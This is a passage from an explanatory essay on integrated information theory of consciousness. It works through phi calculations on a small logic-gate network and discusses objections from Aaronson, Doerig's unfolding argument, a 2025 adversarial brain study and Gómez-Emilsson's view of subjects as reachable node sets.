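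Next we measure how far this is from knowing nothing. We multiply each amount of probability we would have to move by the number of units whose states would change, then add the results. If we know nothing, the four possible earlier states of A and B have a probability of 1/4 each. Once we know that C is off, 00 and 11 have a probability of 1/2 each. To get from the first distribution to the second, we move 1/4 from 01 to 00 and 1/4 from 10 to 11. Each move changes one unit, so the distance is 1/2. For effects, the probabilities for A and B each differ by 1/4, which adds another 1/2, so C's total distance is 1.

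Next, we cut connections by replacing the signals they carry with random noise. If we cut C off from A, C still has its effect on B, and we lose only 1/4. Any cut on the cause side loses 1/2. Under the theory, we take the least damaging cut on each side and keep the smaller loss, so C's value, written φ ("small phi"), is 1/4.

Groups of units also get φ values. If A is on and B is off, C will certainly be on next, but we couldn't be certain of that from the state of A or B alone. Six of the seven units and groups have a φ above zero. The exception is the pair of A and C, whose causes and effects can be separated without losing anything.

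Finally, we cut the whole set into two parts, blocking signals in one direction only. The least damaging cut blocks the signals from A and B to C. The causes and effects of A alone and of B alone survive, but four others disappear. Each of these four counts for its φ multiplied by the distance between its probabilities and those we would assign if we knew nothing about the units' current state.

| What the cut destroys | φ | Distance | φ × distance |
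|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1/4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| A and B together | 1/4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| B and C together | 1/3 | 1.25 | 0.42 |
| A, B and C together | 1/2 | 2 | 1.00 |

The total, 1.92, is the network's Φ ("big phi").

In a one-way chain, Φ is zero. Suppose A sends signals to B, B sends them to C, and nothing comes back. Blocking signals from C to A and B would change nothing, because C doesn't send them any. Φ is still zero in a longer or more complicated chain, since the last unit never affects the rest. Oizumi and colleagues compare such a unit to an employee who types up recordings of board meetings. The board affects what he types, but he isn't part of the board if he can't send anything back.

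The current version keeps the method but changes the numbers. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) restates the features of experience and the physical properties that are supposed to match them, and the theory now uses a different measure of information. *Integrated information theory* (2026), a review, explains that the calculation now gives separate values for the integrated information of a system and for that of its structure of causes and effects. The first, written φₛ, determines which set is a subject, and only the second is called Φ. So 1.92 is the network's Φ in the 2014 version, and we can't use it to work out the exact value in the current one.

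### Only the highest value counts

Many overlapping sets can have a Φ above zero, so the theory needs an exclusion rule, under which only the overlapping set with the highest Φ is conscious. The trio ABC has a higher Φ than any of its pairs, so the trio is the subject. In the 2014 version, a single unit can't be a subject because it can't be divided.

Under the theory, sets of units that don't overlap can each be conscious. Oizumi and colleagues place A, B and C in a larger network with two further units, D and E. The five together have a small Φ, but ABC has a higher one, so ABC forms a subject and the full network doesn't. D and E form a minor subject of their own. The theory's defenders expect a human brain to contain one large subject, mainly in the cerebral cortex, and perhaps many tiny ones. They expect the large subject to split in two if a surgeon cuts the connections between the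 two halves of the cortex.

This would solve the problem of the missing neuron. Your brain minus one cell wouldn't be a second person, because it overlaps with a set that has a higher Φ. But it is strange that so much would depend on a small difference. If two overlapping sets had Φ values of 10 and 9.99, the first would have a rich experience and the second would have none, much as a slight advantage could make one particle dominant on Kadić's theory. Oizumi and colleagues defend exclusion partly by appealing to Occam's razor, saying that we shouldn't multiply causes beyond necessity. That is a good reason not to count the same cause twice in an explanation, but it is less clearly a reason to deny that the smaller set has an experience, since we don't usually think a hand stops existing because it is part of a body.

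Exclusion also makes your consciousness depend on your surroundings. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* describes a workshop whose members communicate so intensely that the group's Φ rises above that of any member. The group would then become conscious, and the members would stop being conscious while they went on talking. Perhaps no conversation could link two brains that closely, but if somebody built a fast enough link, a slight increase in its capacity could eliminate two subjects without changing much in either brain. Anti-nesting rules have a similar consequence.

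### The idle grid

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks the theory implies that the wrong systems are conscious. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist* (2014), he describes a system that treats a list of numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and calculates the polynomial's value at a series of points. CD players correct errors with codes based on this calculation. Every output depends on every input, so however we divide the system, each part depends heavily on the other. Using a simplified definition of Φ, Aaronson shows that a large enough system of this kind would have a higher Φ than any plausible estimate for a human brain. To answer the objection that signals pass through the system in only one direction, he can repeatedly feed the outputs back in as new inputs.

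In his reply, which Aaronson describes in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi agreed that a large network of XOR gates could be conscious. He offered a simpler example, a flat square grid in which each gate is connected to its neighbours. *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory* (Pruss, 2024) considers this grid with every gate at 0. An XOR gate whose inputs are all 0 outputs 0, so nothing in the grid ever changes. The grid's Φ is still roughly proportional to the square root of the number of gates.

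We can see roughly why by cutting the grid in half. A grid of 10,000 gates has 100 on each side, so the cut crosses about 100 connections. With a million gates it crosses about 1,000. Φ has no upper limit, so a big enough grid would be more conscious than any person. But if the same gates formed a line, we could split it by cutting one connection, so its Φ would stay tiny however long it was.

Inactivity doesn't matter because the theory is about what the units would do. If somebody switched on one gate, its neighbours would respond, so even a silent gate carries information about what came before and what will come next. In *Notes on consciousness. (IX) Why Integrated Information Theory fails*, Brette argues that this gives odd results in a brain. Suppose someone is looking at a grey picture, and the neurons that respond to colour are silent. According to the theory, they still contribute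 to her experience because they could fire. If a surgeon removes them, or permanently cools them so that they can't fire, they contribute nothing. But if the cooling device is going to break down, they do contribute. Yet the neurons are silent in all these cases. This is the problem of idle rows again, and the theory's defenders have to accept that unused capacities count.

Tononi didn't think common sense should decide the matter, since it was once common sense that the sun went round the earth. He preferred to test the theory against facts about the brain. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, but removing it hardly affects a person's consciousness. The theory can explain this, because the cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently. Tononi also argued from our experience of space. Even when we stare at a blank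 wall, we experience places as near or far, left or right of one another, and he thought something like a grid must produce this structure.

Aaronson replies that we use clear cases to judge whether a definition captures what we meant, just as we would reject a new thermometer that showed boiling water to be colder than ice. He thinks the grid clearly isn't conscious. He also asks how Tononi knows that the cerebellum feels nothing, since it might have experiences that the rest of the brain can't report. If we aren't allowed to assume that a grid is unconscious, we shouldn't assume it about the cerebellum either. As for the wall, a rope also appears to have places arranged in order, but the theory denies that a line of gates is conscious.

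Tononi has a partial answer about the cerebellum. Whether or not the cerebellum has an experience of its own, a patient who loses it reports that her experience has barely changed. Her report is evidence about which part of the brain belongs to the person speaking, and explaining it counts in the theory's favor. But this evidence doesn't support applying Φ to a grid, because a grid gives no reports.

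Our intuitions about unfamiliar systems may be wrong, but a nation that performs a brain's functions at least shares the brain's organisation. The idle grid doesn't, and the only reason to think it conscious is the theory itself. So it matters how firmly the theory's formula follows from its starting points. Aaronson says he can't find a derivation, and that the formula wouldn't keep changing if there were one. In *Mechanism Integrated Information*, Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues (2021) partly respond by describing a measure that they say is the only one to capture three of the theory's requirements. This narrows the choice of formula for someone who accepts those requirements in their mathematical form, but someone who agrees only that experience is unified could still doubt that a cut in a network measures that unity.

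### A copy without loops

According to integrated information theory, two systems can behave in exactly the same way even though only one is conscious. This is because we can replace a network that has loops with a one-way copy that behaves the same but, on this theory, isn't conscious.

We can copy four ticks of our network with five layers of three units. The first layer holds 010. Each unit in the second layer applies the rule for A, B or C to the first layer, so the second layer holds 101. The third holds 111, the fourth 110 and the fifth 100. These are the states the original network would go through, in the same order. But no signal returns to an earlier layer, so the copy's Φ is zero. A thousand ticks would take 1,001 layers, or 3,003 units.

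Oizumi and colleagues do the same for a network that takes external inputs. The original has a Φ of 0.76 in the state they describe. Given any of 6,561 possible series of inputs, the one-way copy produces the same outputs as the original for at least four ticks. They call the copy a "zombie" because it behaves like a conscious system but feels nothing.

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues turned this construction into an objection they called the unfolding argument. When scientists test a theory of consciousness, they ultimately rely on what people say or do. Suppose we made an unfolded copy of a whole brain that worked for the length of an experiment. The copy would give the same answers as the original, including "yes, I saw the face". The theory implies that the original was right and that the copy had no experience to report, but their answers couldn't show this. Looking inside would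 show that only the original has loops, but not whether loops matter to experience, which is what we wanted to test.

Defenders of the theory accept that behaviour is an unreliable guide outside familiar cases. They propose to test the theory on healthy adults, whose reports we have reason to trust, and then apply it to patients, animals and machines. We use most instruments this way, and it would count against the theory if experience vanished while Φ stayed high. But everyone we can test has a looped brain. However well the theory did, the results would also fit a rival theory on which evolution just happened to use loops to build a system that behaves as people do.

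The argument is a problem for others besides Tononi. We can't use Chalmers's replacement argument to decide whether the unfolded copy is conscious, because the copy is organised differently from the original, and we can't decide from its behaviour either. Only someone who thinks that the right behaviour is enough for consciousness can avoid the difficulty altogether, and they have to accept that a machine that looks up every answer in an enormous table would be conscious too if it behaved the same way.

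### A test on brains

Scientists can still test what integrated information theory implies about where in the brain experience arises. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), by Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, compared it with global neuronal workspace theory. According to that rival theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. Supporters of both theories helped design the study and agreed in advance which results would count against each theory. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data.

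The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers measured brain blood flow in 120 people and the brain's magnetic fields in 102. The other 34 were patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Participants had to spot certain targets, but the main analyses of timing used pictures irrelevant to the task, so that the brain activity would reflect seeing more than deciding or reporting.

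Integrated information theory did well on the first question, which was where the brain holds information about what someone sees. A computer could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy using data from electrodes towards the back of the brain, compared with about 70% using data from the prefrontal cortex. It could also tell which way a face was pointing from the data from the back of the brain, but hardly at all from the prefrontal data. Adding prefrontal data never improved the results. The researchers had agreed, however, that this prediction wasn't critical for the theory.

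The second question was about time. If activity at the back of the brain makes up the experience, it should last as long as the picture does. Activity lasted that long at 25 of the 657 electrodes there. The activity as a whole also carried lasting information about whether the picture was a face or an object, but information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared. Many of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the first burst, but in the main analysis none showed both.

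Integrated information theory did badly on the third question. It predicts that areas at the back of the brain should stay in sync throughout an experience, because it holds that the experience depends on how those areas act on one another. The researchers found only brief synchrony, mostly at lower frequencies than the theory predicted. Using a second method, they found brief links in the expected frequency range, and links between the prefrontal cortex and the areas that respond to faces and objects, as workspace theorists had hoped.

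Each side can find support in these results. A defender of integrated information theory can say that the back of the brain held nearly all the detail for as long as people saw the picture, and that a few scattered electrodes might have missed synchrony. A workspace theorist can point to the prefrontal information about categories and to the links at the right moment. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, neither theory's central prediction was fully confirmed, the researchers declined to name a winner, and workspace theorists have since published their own interpretation of the data. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) published a protocol for a further test in monkeys and mice.

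None of this work measured Φ, which Oizumi and colleagues say is impractical to calculate in full for more than about a dozen units because the number of sets and cuts grows so fast. Ferrante and colleagues point out that either side could give up a claim about the brain and keep the mathematics behind it. So even results that clearly favored the back of the brain would not have shown whether exclusion is the right way to draw a subject's boundary.

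### Gliders and gears

A more radical objection is that no calculation could find a subject in a network like ours, because the network contains none. Andrés Gómez-Emilsson argues in *Fixed Buckets Can't (Phenomenally) Bind* that a system can never be a real whole if we specify its units in advance and each unit updates by a fixed rule based on a limited neighbourhood. On his view, any unity the system seems to have comes from how we describe it.

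His main example is the glider in Conway's Game of Life, a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four ticks. No cell moves, though people watching the screen see a small creature crawling across it. Each cell switches on or off because of the cells next to it, and would do the same if nobody had noticed the pattern. Leibniz made a similar point about a flock of sheep.

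Gómez-Emilsson allows that Φ measures real causal connections and not just correlations, but he compares the units to two meshed gears. Turning one turns the other, but they remain two gears. If meshing fused them, the fusion might spread to every other gear in the machine, just as Goff's bond might spread through the universe.

He thinks the exclusion rule makes matters worse, because finding the highest Φ requires comparing all the possible sets, which the units can't do. This complaint seems mistaken. One mountain in a range is the highest whether or not anyone has surveyed them, and *Integrated information theory* stresses that its algorithm is a tool for researchers, not a process that produces consciousness. His more serious complaint is that the gates in a grid follow their rules in the same way wherever Φ is highest, so which set is the subject has no effect on what happens next.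 A defender can reply that Φ is made up of the units' causal powers, so a subject acts whenever its units act. But the same units would have acted in the same way if a larger set had excluded them.

How convincing the glider is depends on what we expect of a whole. We can predict everything in the Game of Life from single cells. The same may be true of a table and its particles, but few people doubt that tables exist. Gómez-Emilsson needs to say that a subject is different because its unity is there for the subject itself, not just for an observer. Many people would agree, but it doesn't follow that this unity has to show up as an exception to local rules. Someone who is sure that brains are conscious and made of cells and molecules obeying local laws could conclude that local rules are compatible with a real subject. Gómez-Emilsson concludes instead that there must be something in nature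 that isn't built from fixed units.

### Nodes that can all reach one another

He illustrates his idea with a simple model made of nodes, which stand for elementary qualities of experience, and arrows, which show which nodes influence which. He calls a subject a monad and defines it as a largest possible set of nodes in which you can get from any node to any other by following the arrows. Unlike Leibniz's monads, it can have any number of members.

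Our network forms one such set, because every unit influences the other two. Suppose we add a sensor that sends signals to A but receives none. The sensor can influence all three units, but they can't influence it, so it stays outside the set. If we then ran a wire from C to the sensor, the sensor would join the set.

This rule solves part of the boundary problem without requiring us to compare values or break ties. Two subjects can never overlap, because if they shared a node, we could pass through it from any member of one to any member of the other, and they would be a single set.

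At each step in the model, the members of a set settle on a joint state. Gómez-Emilsson illustrates this with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links that lead to them. In its simplest form, each node repeatedly divides its weight equally among the nodes it points to. If A, B and C each point to the other two and A starts with all the weight, B and C have 1/2 each after the first round. In the second round, A gets 1/4 from each of them, so it has 1/2, while B and C have 1/4 each. After the third, the weights are 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8, and they continue to approach 1/3 each. When all the weights are 1/3, each node gives away 1/3 and receives 1/6 from each of the other two, so nothing changes.

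Only this final state is visible from outside, not the rounds that led to it, so for the rest of the world the subject changes in a single step. The arrows then rearrange, partly in response to these results, and new sets form. What counts as one thing in the system can therefore change from step to step.

The weights of 1/3 depend only on the wiring. They would be the same if all three gates were AND gates, and they don't change between states 100 and 111, so they can't be what the network experiences. Gómez-Emilsson offers PageRank only as a proof of concept and says the real process could be much richer.

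Nodes also can't be one subject merely because they can all reach one another. In the idle grid, neighbouring gates influence each other, so every gate can reach every other. If this were sufficient, the grid would be one subject, and so would two people in conversation and the line of gates that even Tononi excludes. The Game of Life would also qualify, since a change in one cell can spread to its neighbours and come back. Gómez-Emilsson can answer that none of these systems settles on a joint state behind a boundary and then acts as one thing. That seems to be what he intends, but then the hidden joint step explains most of what makes the nodes one subject, and the rule about arrows explains much less.

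So far he has no confirmed example of such a step in nature. He says ordinary fields won't do because each point affects only the points next to it, and a soap bubble likewise takes its shape from local pulls. He is more hopeful about the Aharonov–Bohm effect, in which a magnetic field affects an electron that never passes through it. The effect depends on whether the electron's path goes round the field. He suggests that hollow tubes inside neurons might use something similar, but calls this speculation. The effect shows that physics can depend on the shape of a whole path, but not that anything inside a boundary settles on a joint state, let alone has an experience.

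### Could a computer imitate such a subject?

A commenter on the essay points out that all the systems it describes are computable, so an ordinary computer, or even the Game of Life, could run the model and get the same results at every step. The commenter asks whether such a copy would be a zombie.

Gómez-Emilsson replies that the copy would be possible but awkward. To make a large set of nodes appear to change all at once, the computer would have to pause the rest of the simulated world, work through the rounds one by one, store the intermediate results, and resume when the weights had settled. The larger the set, the longer this would take. He thinks somebody would have to design such a system, and that evolution would not favor simulated wholes that took so long to compute.

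This may help explain why brains would use real wholes, if there are any, but it doesn't show that the copy would feel nothing. Block's slow-living beings are already a reason to doubt that speed matters, and a system that somebody designed at great expense could still be conscious.

His other reply is that the simulated boundary exists only for someone who knows how to read the machine. The computer performs thousands of small updates, and an observer has to choose to skip most of them and treat the rest as one event. So he doesn't think the copy is quite a zombie, because it doesn't even have the causal structure it simulates. This reply assumes that what a machine computes depends on an interpreter, a view Chalmers would reject. We could also build the machine so that a physical switch held back every signal from the set until its weights had settled. Nothing outside could then respond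 to the unfinished results, whether or not anyone was reading the machine. The copy would have a boundary with real effects, although its parts would still be fixed units following local rules. If Gómez-Emilsson denies that this is enough, he needs to say what else a boundary has to do for there to be a subject inside it.
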